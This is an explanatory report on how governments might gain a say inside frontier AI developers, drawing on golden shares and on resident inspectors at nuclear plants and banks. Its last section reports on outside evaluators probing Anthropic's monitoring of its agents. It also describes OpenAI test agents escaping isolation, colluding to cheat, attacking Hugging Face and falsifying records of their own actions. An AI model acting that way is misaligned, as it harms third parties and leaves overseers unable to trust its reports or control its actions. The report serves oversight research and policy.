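# Government observers and golden shares in the governance of AI developers

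## Ways a government can have a say inside a private company

Governments usually deal with private companies from outside, through laws, licences, fines and courts. Some also take a place inside the company. American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants, British ministers kept special shares in several industries they privatised in the 1980s, Chinese state funds hold one percent of some internet firms, and since 2025 the US government has held a share in U.S. Steel that carries vetoes. In 2026 American officials, legislators and executives began to discuss similar arrangements for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. How much power such an arrangement gives a government depends on a few parts of company law.

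### Shareholders, directors and officers

Shareholders run very little of a company's business. They elect the directors, can usually remove them, and vote on a short list of fundamental changes, such as a merger or the sale of the whole business. The board of directors appoints and oversees the chief executive and approves the largest commitments, and directors owe legal duties of care and loyalty. The chief executive and other senior managers, known as the officers, decide nearly everything else, including whom to hire, what to build and when to launch it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account of the company's own governance, points out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that the main mechanisms of accountability therefore push a board towards stockholders' financial interests.

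Officers, and sometimes the board, decide whether to start a training run or release a model. Shareholders do not normally vote on these decisions, so a government that holds ordinary shares can influence them only indirectly, by helping to choose the directors.

A company's charter (called the "certificate of incorporation" in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated) sets its purpose, the number of shares it may issue and the rights of each class of share. Many companies have a single class, with one vote per share and an equal claim on dividends, but the charter can set almost any other arrangement. It can give one class ten votes per share and another none. It can also give a class the right to elect certain directors, to be notified of a merger in advance, or to block one. Changing a Delaware charter normally takes a board resolution and a majority of the outstanding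 votes, and if the change would harm a class's special rights, that class usually gets a separate vote. Lawyers put rights in the charter when they want them to last, because a new board cannot remove them on its own.

The charter can also widen what directors may consider. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic acknowledges that the form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to anyone who represents it.

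### From inspector to owner

Governments have used seven main instruments to get a say inside companies. They run here roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Instrument | What the holder can see | What the holder can stop | Whom the holder answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspector: a regulator's employee stationed permanently at one site or firm | Daily operations, records and staff | Little in person; the regulator can issue orders under statute | The regulator |
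| Board observer: attends board meetings and receives the papers, without a vote | What the board sees, apart from items it withholds | Nothing | The authority that sent the observer, within the limits of a confidentiality agreement |
| Appointed director: a voting board member whom a public authority chooses | Everything the board sees | Nothing alone, with one vote among several | In law the company, whatever the appointing authority expects |
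| Passive stake: shares held for their value, with no board seat and with votes given up or tied to the board's advice | The accounts and reports that every shareholder gets | Almost nothing | The treasury or public fund that owns the shares |
| Voting stake: ordinary shares with their votes intact | Much the same as a passive holder | Whatever its votes are numerous enough to defeat | The ministry or fund that owns the shares |
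| Golden share: a share, often of trivial money value, with a veto over listed decisions | What its terms oblige the company to disclose | Each listed decision, however the other shareholders vote | The minister or official who exercises the veto |
| Full ownership | Whatever it asks for | Anything, if necessary by replacing the board | Ministers and, through them, the legislature |

More access to information about a company does not necessarily give a government more power to block its decisions. An inspector who spends every day at a plant learns far more about it than a government with a tenth of the shares, which reads the same quarterly report as everyone else. But the inspector's power comes from the agency behind them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) traces the strength of bank supervision to three conditions: the bank cannot stop the supervisor's pay,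 the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and the escalation ends in a power to act, for instance by blocking a dividend. An outsider with the same access but none of these conditions can only look and warn. The paper's test of independence is "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension", which is equally useful for observers and directors.

A government that appoints a director instead of an observer gains a vote, but a director is less free to represent the government or report back to it. An observer may speak for the authority that sent him or her and report back to it as far as the confidentiality agreement allows, though the company can ask the observer to leave while the board takes legal advice. A director stays and votes, but normally owes the same duties as every other director, has to keep the board's confidences, and risks a lawsuit for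 following a minister's wishes against the company's interest. An observer can therefore be more useful to a government that mainly wants information.

A passive stake is placed here because it is the lowest form of ownership, although it gives a government less control than a single board seat. The US government's holding in the chipmaker Intel is close to a passive stake. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*, the government got 9.9% of the company in August 2025 by converting grants into shares at $20.47 each. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, recommends a similar arrangement for AI companies, in which a separate public fund would hold the shares and its votes would be capped or suspended.

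Such a stake lets a government block almost nothing the company does, but it may give the company influence over how the government behaves. Kalash warns that a state with money in an AI company may become less willing to investigate it or enforce competition law against it. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) raises the same worry about model releases, because a government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial interest in its own decision about whether to hold a model back.

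### A sale at a company with 100 shares

A hypothetical company has 100 shares, each with one vote. The founders own 45, outside investors own 50 and the government owns 5. A foreign buyer proposes a merger, and the board approves it. The charter also requires a majority of all the votes, which is 51. The government votes against the merger and everyone else votes in favour, so it passes by 95 to 5.

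Five votes matter only when the others split almost evenly. If the remaining shareholders divide 48 to 47 in favour, the government can defeat the merger 52 to 48 by voting against it, but it can't count on such a close split. To guarantee a block on its own, it would need 50 shares. If the charter required a two-thirds majority, 34 would be enough, and under a three-quarters rule, 26.

Now suppose the government sells its five shares to the investors and takes one new share instead, which is worth a dollar, pays no dividend and carries no vote on ordinary business. The company amends its charter so that no merger, sale of the business or transfer of the headquarters abroad can take effect without the written consent of the new share's holder. The buyer makes the same offer again, and all 100 ordinary votes go in favour, but the minister withholds consent, so the merger cannot close.

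The list of protected decisions must include changes to the list itself, because shareholders could otherwise vote to remove the veto from the charter and then sell the company. A buyer could also avoid a merger by buying shares from individual shareholders, so a drafter may add a rule that nobody can hold more than, say, 15 shares without the minister's consent. Even then, the minister has no say over who becomes chief executive, what the company trains or when it releases a model, unless the charter lists those decisions too.

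### Two uses of the term "golden share"

Many writers on AI policy use the term much more loosely. *The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, from the free-market think tank R Street, applies it to any partial government stake, including the 5% that OpenAI has discussed giving to the US government. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* treats the U.S. Steel golden share as the start of a series of direct equity positions in more than a dozen companies, which groups a veto with shareholdings. From here on, "golden share" has the narrower meaning of a share that lets its holder veto specified company decisions, however few shares it owns.

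R Street's starkest case of a golden share, the French carmaker Renault, involved a minority voting stake and no special share. In April 2015 Renault's board asked shareholders to keep the rule of one vote per share, against a new law that doubled the votes of long-term holders such as the state. The economy minister spent about $1.3 billion to raise the government's holding temporarily from 15% to almost 20%, and the resolution failed. It needed two-thirds of the votes cast, so a large minority could defeat it, much as 34 shares can in the invented company. The episode is good evidence for R Street's wider argument that a minority voting stake can give a government real power. It is poor evidence about vetoes written into a charter, and no evidence that a 5% stake would work in the same way.

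### Who controls the main AI developers

Special classes of shares already determine who governs several leading AI developers, though private individuals and trusts hold them. Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in order to sell shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds Class T stock, which gives it the right to elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold a Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the trust fills four of the seven board seats and the founders' share decides the other three. Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, which has no votes except where the law requires them.

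The public can buy only Class A shares. Together, these shares never carry more than 49.9% of the vote, however many exist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A government that bought 5% of them would therefore have about 2.5% of the votes on general matters and no vote in choosing the trust's four directors.

The trust's power is narrower than a veto. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a right to advance notice of certain key actions by the board. As first designed, the trust also had "failsafe" provisions that let large enough supermajorities of stockholders change its powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the current terms as letting the founders and employees together overrule it. Anyone drafting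 a government's special share would face the same problem of who can change or remove its powers.

A government could not win control of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI by buying ordinary shares on the market. It would have to bargain for special rights with the people who already control the company, or obtain those rights by law. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the board of OpenAI's for-profit company, in which Microsoft and other investors hold large stakes. Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes through shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in the same way. Elon Musk's xAI became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026.

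### Soft nationalization

Several events in 2026 made the question urgent. In February the Department of War threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry, to force changes to Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic had refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The quarrel ended with the department labelling the company a supply-chain risk, according to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*. In the spring Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability, and in June the government temporarily restricted access to a public version, Fable 5. Officials, cloud providers and the company seem to have improvised that decision, with no settled rule on who had the authority to make it, according to The Cairo Review's *Will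 Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. OpenAI then delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and six days later news broke of its talks about a 5% public stake. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed taking half the stock of three developers, with votes and board seats, as Fortune (2026) reported. In July OpenAI discovered that AI agents under test had broken into another company's systems.

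Writers on AI policy see such events as "soft nationalization", in which a state gradually gains control over a company without buying it. The Cairo Review describes the likely American path in stages. The government first learns what developers are doing through reporting requirements and model tests. It then requires its permission for some training runs or releases. After that, it draws developers into defence and intelligence work, with secure facilities and priority access to chips and power. Seizing a company becomes a serious option only if these steps fail or there is a crisis, partly because it would raise hard questions about compensation and constitutional law. An executive order of June 2026 fits the first stage. It created a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, and rejected any licensing requirement.

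The term "soft nationalization" is most useful where officials gain a say over particular decisions inside a company, such as whether to release a finished model. R Street's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* applies it to equity stakes and wealth-sharing deals, a definition that includes a passive 5% holding but excludes a compulsory licence. The wider usage is too broad if it includes any reporting duty or inspection, since nearly every industry has these and American banks and nuclear plants would have qualified long ago.

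Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expected governments to become more involved as AI gained military and economic importance, and found no credible account of how a light-touch approach could remain stable. Governments did become more involved in 2026, as they expected, but applied most of their pressure through procurement, threats and informal requests, which require no change to a company's charter and give the government no seat on its board.

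## Resident inspectors at nuclear plants and large banks

American regulators station staff permanently at nuclear power plants and the largest banks. Even with daily access, these officials have sometimes missed dangerous problems, or noticed them and failed to get them fixed.

### How nuclear inspectors work

Until the late 1970s, federal inspectors travelled to reactors from five regional offices. GAO (1979), Congress's audit office, reported that they spent only about a quarter of their time on site and most of the rest preparing for visits and writing them up. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, admitted that they therefore had to place considerable trust in the companies' own records. A trial that began in 1974 stationed two inspectors near the plants to cover four sites between them. The NRC began a permanent programme in 1978.

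Twenty inspectors took up posts that year. The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 led the NRC to expand faster, although responding to it first drew people away. By the end of that September, the NRC had 40 inspectors in place against a target of 49. By 1981, it had inspectors at every operating plant, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

A federal regulation, 10 C.F.R. § 50.70, gives resident inspectors at nuclear plants their right of entry (FindLaw, 2025). The company must give them a rent-free office on site where nobody can see or overhear them. Once they pass the usual identity and safety checks, it must also give them the same immediate access as regular employees. Nobody at the plant may warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. When the NRC proposed these terms in 1978, it received 26 comments, of which 16 called the office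 space excessive and 8 raised concerns about access.

Every nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors. The NRC says that on an ordinary day they visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, watch tests and repairs, and walk through parts of the plant. They also check whether the company has fixed the faults it recorded. Employees can bring them safety complaints. They do some inspections at night or at weekends. An inspector can stay at one plant for up to seven years, must disclose any earlier ties to people who work there, and is supposed to avoid social events that involve plant staff.

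A resident inspector cannot personally order a reactor to shut down and has to persuade several other people to act. The inspector first tells the plant's managers, who have to correct any breach of the rules. If the problem is more than minor, NRC staff grade it by its likely effect on the risk of an accident, from green (very low) through white and yellow to red. The company normally deals with a green finding through its own repair programme. Anything worse brings extra inspections and the attention of more senior officials. The NRC can also issue a notice of violation, impose a fine, or order the company to change how it runs the plant. In the most serious cases it can suspend the licence, immediately if safety requires it, and the company can contest the order at a hearing.

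### The hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor vessel's steel lid, which was more than six inches thick. At the bottom of the hole, only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held in the high-pressure cooling water. Operators add boric acid to that water to help control the nuclear reaction, and the water had been leaking through a cracked nozzle for years.

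Resident inspectors had worked at the plant throughout. GAO concluded in 2004 that they had known of boric acid deposits on the lid and of clogged air monitors, but had not been alarmed by either. The inspectors had the access they needed but did not understand what the signs meant together.

Officials at headquarters made a different mistake. In the autumn of 2001 they were worried about cracked nozzles at plants of this type, and they drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for an inspection by the end of the year. The company asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later found that a wish to save the company money had strongly influenced that decision. The company had also misled the NRC about the condition of the lid, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. More inspectors might have recognised the corrosion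 sooner, but they could not have made headquarters issue the order.

### Fewer inspection hours from 2026

The number of residents has varied with the NRC's confidence in the industry. From 1988, the agency's policy was to station one more inspector at each site than the site had reactors. It put the policy under review in 1999 (NRC, 1999) and then dropped it. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, this eliminated about three dozen posts, or a fifth of the on-site force. The NRC has sometimes had difficulty filling the remaining posts. In 2025, seven resident offices fell below 90% of their intended staffing, though the NRC describes this as better than in previous years.

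King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, proposed a much larger change, a 38% cut in direct inspection hours. The standard programme then took 2,012 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site, down only slightly from 2,165 in 2000. King, the NRC's executive director for operations, argued that safety had improved much faster than inspection hours had fallen. The yearly number of events that could have led to serious accidents had fallen by about 60% in 25 years. Emergency reactor shutdowns had roughly halved, and the average yearly number of findings worse than green had been about 70% lower since 2015 than before.

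These trends show that the plants have become safer, but not how much inspection they need to stay safe. Every plant had resident inspectors over the whole period, so nobody can separate their effect from that of better equipment and maintenance. King concedes that the trends cannot yield an exact number of inspection hours. The plan keeps at least two residents at every existing large plant and gives them some work that regional specialists used to do. It leaves open whether the next generation of reactors will have residents. It also reduces the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, the problem at Davis-Besse, citing inspectors' survey answers and the industry's record.

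*Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records the commissioners' approval on 25 March. They moved one engineering inspection from every year to every three years, and told staff to review the combined effect of this and other regulatory changes within two years of the agency's new reactor rules. They also allowed inspections to be restored if safety declines significantly. In September, a letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had studied those combined effects before acting, since it was revising 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents at the same time.

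### How bank examiners work

Three federal agencies examine American banks: the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The OCC's power over national banks is the oldest. Under 12 U.S.C. § 481, its examiners can thoroughly examine all of a bank's affairs as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary, and can question its officers under oath.

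Examiners visit small banks periodically, while the largest banks have dedicated teams. In 2014 the Fed assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the biggest banking groups, and the OCC has traditionally kept examiners in the banks' offices. The examiners spend most of their time reading internal reports, some of which arrive daily, and asking managers how they reached particular decisions. Occasionally they study one subject in depth, such as property loans. They do not sit on the bank's board, although some governments also send observers to bank boards.

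Examiners usually rate the bank once a year, from 1 (best) to 5, on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to meet withdrawals) and sensitivity to market changes. The agencies keep these ratings confidential. A poor rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premiums and can require it to get approval for new directors and senior managers. Examiners raise a specific fault in a notice called a "matter requiring attention", which carries no immediate penalty. If the bank does not respond, the agency can negotiate an agreement with it, issue a cease-and-desist order, fine it or remove its officers. The agency can also delay a merger, which banks may fear more than a reprimand because mergers are urgent.

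In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), the former Fed governor Daniel Tarullo considers why banks need supervisors with so much discretion when they already have to obey thousands of detailed rules. He starts from the fact that nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure directly. An environmental agency can measure what comes out of a chimney, but a bank regulator has to use substitutes, such as a minimum level of capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses). A bank can meet these requirements while becoming more dangerous.

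Tarullo's example is an early international rule on credit lines, which are promises to lend on request. Banks needed capital only for lines longer than a year, so they offered many that lasted just under a year. These lines complied with the rule, but the risk was higher than the people who wrote it had assumed. Supervisors inside the banks could see this happening when outsiders could not, and advocates of similar supervision for AI developers cite the same advantage.

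British supervisors work mostly from their own offices. They read the banks' reports, meet regularly with executives and directors, and visit to examine something closely. They can also require a bank to pay for a report by an outside expert. This distance makes it harder for supervisors to grow close to the bank's staff, but it does not guarantee that they will be strict or attentive. Before the run on the mortgage lender Northern Rock in 2007, the Financial Services Authority, then the British regulator, had allowed three years between its full assessments of the bank. For work that consists largely of reading documents and talking to people, the number of supervisors and the frequency of their checks probably matter more than whether they work inside the bank.

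### What closer supervision does to a bank

Comparing closely supervised banks with others is misleading, because supervisors spend most time on the banks that worry them. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem by using the Fed's division of the country into twelve districts. Records of supervisors' hours show that the largest banks in each district get extra attention, even after allowing for their size and complexity. A medium-sized bank can be among the largest in one district but not in another, so the paper matches the largest banks in each district with similar banks that rank lower by size in other districts. The banks with more supervision held less risky loans, had steadier results and suffered less in industry downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

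This is good evidence that additional supervision reduces ordinary risk at little cost to the bank. However, it comes from comparing more supervision with less, so it does not show whether the supervisors need to be in the building.

Two other studies used sudden changes in supervision to measure its effects. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) examined savings and loan associations (specialised mortgage lenders) in the American South after their regulator's regional office moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983 and lost much of its staff. With fewer examinations, the lenders grew faster and made riskier loans, and their failures cost more. Granja and Leuz (2024) studied banks that were moved to stricter regulators after Congress abolished their lenient one. These banks increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10%, although bankers often warn that strict supervision will reduce lending.

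Tarullo accepts that supervision makes banks safer on the whole, but doubts that it reliably catches serious weaknesses in a bank that obeys the rules. Three of the 30 largest US banks failed within two months in 2023. An average effect across hundreds of banks provides little information about such failures, which are rare but cause much of the damage.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The first of the three was Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank for technology start-ups, which had quadrupled in size in a few years. About 45% of deposits across the industry were uninsured, but at Silicon Valley Bank the figure was 94%, so its customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. As rates rose in 2022, it gave up its protection against further increases. It also had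 no chief risk officer for most of that year.

The bank broke few rules. Accounting rules let it ignore the fall in value of bonds it did not plan to sell, so it reported $15 billion of equity at the end of 2022. At market prices, its equity was about minus $3 billion. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold, and the next day customers withdrew more than $40 billion. They had asked to withdraw about $100 billion more by the following morning, when regulators closed the bank.

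Fed supervisors had missed some of this. They concentrated on how the bank managed its liquidity risk and paid too little attention to how much cash it could raise. But they did identify weaknesses, and the Fed's April 2023 review counted 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the number at similar banks. When the bank's models gave alarming results, its managers changed the assumptions, and the supervisors did not respond forcefully. In July 2022 the bank failed to meet a new requirement to hold enough liquid assets for thirty days, and the supervisors took no action. They began preparing an enforcement agreement that summer but had not finished it when the bank collapsed.

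Tarullo cautions that reports written after a failure make past decisions look worse than they did at the time, and that nobody writes reports on the banks that supervision saved. The reports also leave unclear how much of the delay came from patient examiners and how much from superiors who demanded more proof. Either way, the Fed had access to the bank, the legal power to issue orders, and enough information to justify using that power, but it did not act in time.

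### Material and cultural capture

Resident inspectors are at particular risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator starts to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. They meet the same managers every week, decide for themselves what to pursue, and work largely in secret. Capture can be material, when officials go easy on a company because they hope for something from it, usually a job. It can also be cultural, when they come to see problems as the company's managers do.

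In 2004, after the OCC's chief examiner at Riggs Bank in Washington had gone to work for the bank, Congress restricted such moves. Senior examiners who had broad, continuing responsibility for a bank for at least two of their last twelve months in government may not work for it as an employee, director or paid consultant for one year after leaving. Violators can face a fine of up to $250,000 and an industry ban of up to five years. The rule does not cover junior staff, and senior examiners can still join a rival bank immediately.

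The evidence that the prospect of future jobs makes examiners lenient is weaker than commonly believed. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) studied how workers move between regulators and banks, and concluded that banks hire examiners mainly for their expertise, especially when enforcement becomes tougher. Tarullo adds that banks have good reason to hire the most rigorous examiners. A cooling-off period is still worthwhile because it removes an obvious temptation and has only modest drawbacks, but it would probably have made little difference at Silicon Valley Bank.

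Cultural capture is harder to prove and to prevent. In a 2009 internal review at the New York Fed, one employee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. The usual remedy is to rotate inspectors, after at most seven years at a nuclear plant and commonly after about five at a large bank. Rotation breaks up friendships, but it also loses the detailed knowledge that justifies having a dedicated team. Agencies can reduce that loss by moving people one at a time, or by keeping the team in place and having outsiders review its conclusions.

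Another remedy is a horizontal examination, in which one team examines the same subject at several banks. Its members are less beholden to any one bank's managers and can see when a practice is unusual. Governments can also give two agencies responsibility for the same bank. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) studied American banks that state and federal examiners take turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded the banks' ratings about twice as often as state examiners did. A second agency can therefore correct a lenient one, although banks may reasonably complain that their rating depends on which agency inspects them.

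Tarullo thinks that writers on bank failures blame capture too much, and he points to how supervisory agencies manage their own examiners. Senior officials cannot watch what examiners do each day, so they issue lists of priorities. An examiner who works through the list has at least some protection from blame if the bank later fails. One who neglects it to pursue an unfamiliar danger risks a reprimand, and if superiors reject the concern, the bank may learn that it can ignore that examiner. Most of the supervisors Tarullo asked about this said that a bank failure was unlikely and far away, while the harm to their careers from departing from the agency's priorities was immediate. Rotation and cooling-off periods do not address this problem.

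Elected politicians can also weaken supervision. When the banking agencies proposed guidance on risky commercial property lending in 2006, members of Congress from both parties protested that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed in the years that followed, many with heavy losses on such loans.

### The dispute over bank supervision since 2025

President Trump's appointees at the banking agencies have sharply cut supervision. The Fed announced in October 2025 that it would reduce its supervisory staff by 30%. The same month, the OCC and FDIC proposed to limit the legal term "unsafe or unsound practice" mainly to conduct likely to materially harm a bank's finances. In November, the Fed changed its ratings so that a large bank can count as well managed even if its governance and controls are deficient. Since April 2026, Fed examiners have needed specific approval for any horizontal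 examination.

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, defends the new approach as a shift from paperwork and process to real financial danger. Tarullo agrees that examiners sometimes pester banks over minor matters, or insist on one "best practice" where another method works as well. Silicon Valley Bank partly supports her argument, because its examiners did spend too much time on process. But the bank's reported capital was comfortably above the minimum shortly before it failed, so examiners who judged it mainly by such figures would have had even less reason to intervene. The warnings came from how the bank was run, including its empty risk office and altered models.

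Tarullo worries more that agency leaders can relax supervision without changing any published rule, and that outsiders learn the effect only when a bank fails. In June 2026 the Supreme Court made political control easier by ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the heads of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Tarullo expects the reasoning to apply to the OCC and FDIC, but a ruling on the same day appears to exempt the Fed.

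Tarullo places more hope in AI than in other possible reforms. An agency's own model would read the banks' data, their correspondence and the confidential supervisory files, and flag anything unusual. Examiners would have to investigate each warning and report what they did about it. That could help an examiner who has spotted something outside the official priorities, and it would leave a record of who decided to ignore it. The system would not help much if the agency's leaders did not want to act on the warnings.

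## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are the nearest thing AI developers have to resident inspectors. They are outside assessors with employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents. The first one started work in March 2026.

Before then, outside testers usually examined a model over the internet, shortly before its release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests miss risks that arise inside the company. Developers now use their most capable models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, such as writing code, running experiments and helping to train later models. The danger depends on what those agents can access, how much of their activity the company monitors, and whether anyone acts on the alerts, none of which an outsider can learn by testing the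 model alone.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

David Rein works for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. In March 2026 he spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems it uses to monitor and restrain its own agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available for questions. He found several weaknesses the company had not known about, and it fixed one of them within a day. According to METR (2026), none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, the model it was then using.

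Rein concluded that the monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend), probably within days or weeks, but would miss others. Much of his confidence rested on the models knowing little about how the monitoring worked and being poor at planning. When he asked them to tell good ideas for an attack from bad ones, the best model scored 59%, little better than guessing, while a human specialist got about 90% on a sample of the questions. Neither weakness is likely to last as models improve, so the result is weak evidence about Anthropic's safety a year later.

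Anthropic received the full 26-page report, and some of Rein's colleagues at METR saw a redacted version. METR published more detailed findings in May. The exercise involved one person and part of one company's safeguards, and METR's account does not mention any test of whether alerts reached someone who would act on them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder reported that OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to discover that its own models were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

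Other developers had similar failures. On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during tests (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Anthropic had wrongly left its test machines connected to the internet. A comparable incident at Meta became public in August.

OpenAI invited METR to investigate how its agents had behaved. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, arrived on 29 July for a two-day visit. They raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and later about gaps in it. The company invited them back twice in August, and they spent six days there in total.

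METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. It found that many of the agents had faced impossible tasks and had worked together to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, whereas The Decoder had described an attempt to steal the solutions. Some agents also falsified records of their own actions. The investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, which is worrying for any company that relies on such records to supervise its models.

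OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the investigators answered seven specific questions. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's response. The investigators could not run the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had also withdrawn from its own researchers. About 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. The three investigators could not read the rest in the time available, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

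METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. METR kept the right to indicate whether important material was missing, and it stated that the report noted every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. METR also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. It stands by its conclusions, but admits that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future influenced its decisions during drafting and redaction.

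### What Amodei and Altman promised

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. A few days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators permanently. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), they would have the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. Amodei promised them desks, badges and company laptops, and the right to publish their main findings and reveal what access they had or had not received.

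Anthropic would have no editorial control over what the evaluators published, but it could redact material that was legally privileged, commercially sensitive, a security risk or confidential to someone else. It could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. These limits on the developer are much tighter than those in the terms METR accepted at OpenAI. The exception for commercial sensitivity could still cover a lot, since AI developers treat most details of how they train models as trade secrets.

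OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, doubts that such promises always last, noting that OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" safety unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year. Ough also suggests that Amodei's plan might help keep legislators away, but in November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law on frontier AI with embedded evaluators as one of its five elements.

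Anthropic had begun to carry out its promise by then. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The company was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's July incident. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that evaluators will monitor the figures the company reports on how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power.

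METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. It had reviewed earlier risk reports before it had a team inside the company, so these reviews alone do not show how much the new access has added. At OpenAI, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing the company's monitoring of its agents and found several new weaknesses, which METR announced on 22 October. By December 2026, Anthropic had the beginnings of a standing arrangement, while both known assessments at OpenAI had been temporary.

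### Seven choices about how to run an assessment

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, published their paper nine days after Amodei's announcement. They identify seven matters that a developer and an evaluator should settle before the work begins.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what agents can do and reach; whether models behave as intended | All three at a minimum |
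| How should they gather information? | Using internal systems, talking to staff, reading documents | All three, with access equal to that of staff doing similar work |
| How long should they stay? | A fixed period; until they finish; continuously | Continuously |
| When should they investigate? | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | All the time, with special investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
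| What terms should they agree on? | Access, security, independence and legal protection | All four, before work starts |
| What should they publish? | Nothing; the fact that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Where should they take serious concerns? | No set route; a senior safety employee; the board or a similar body; a government | The employee and then the board, with a government as a later addition |

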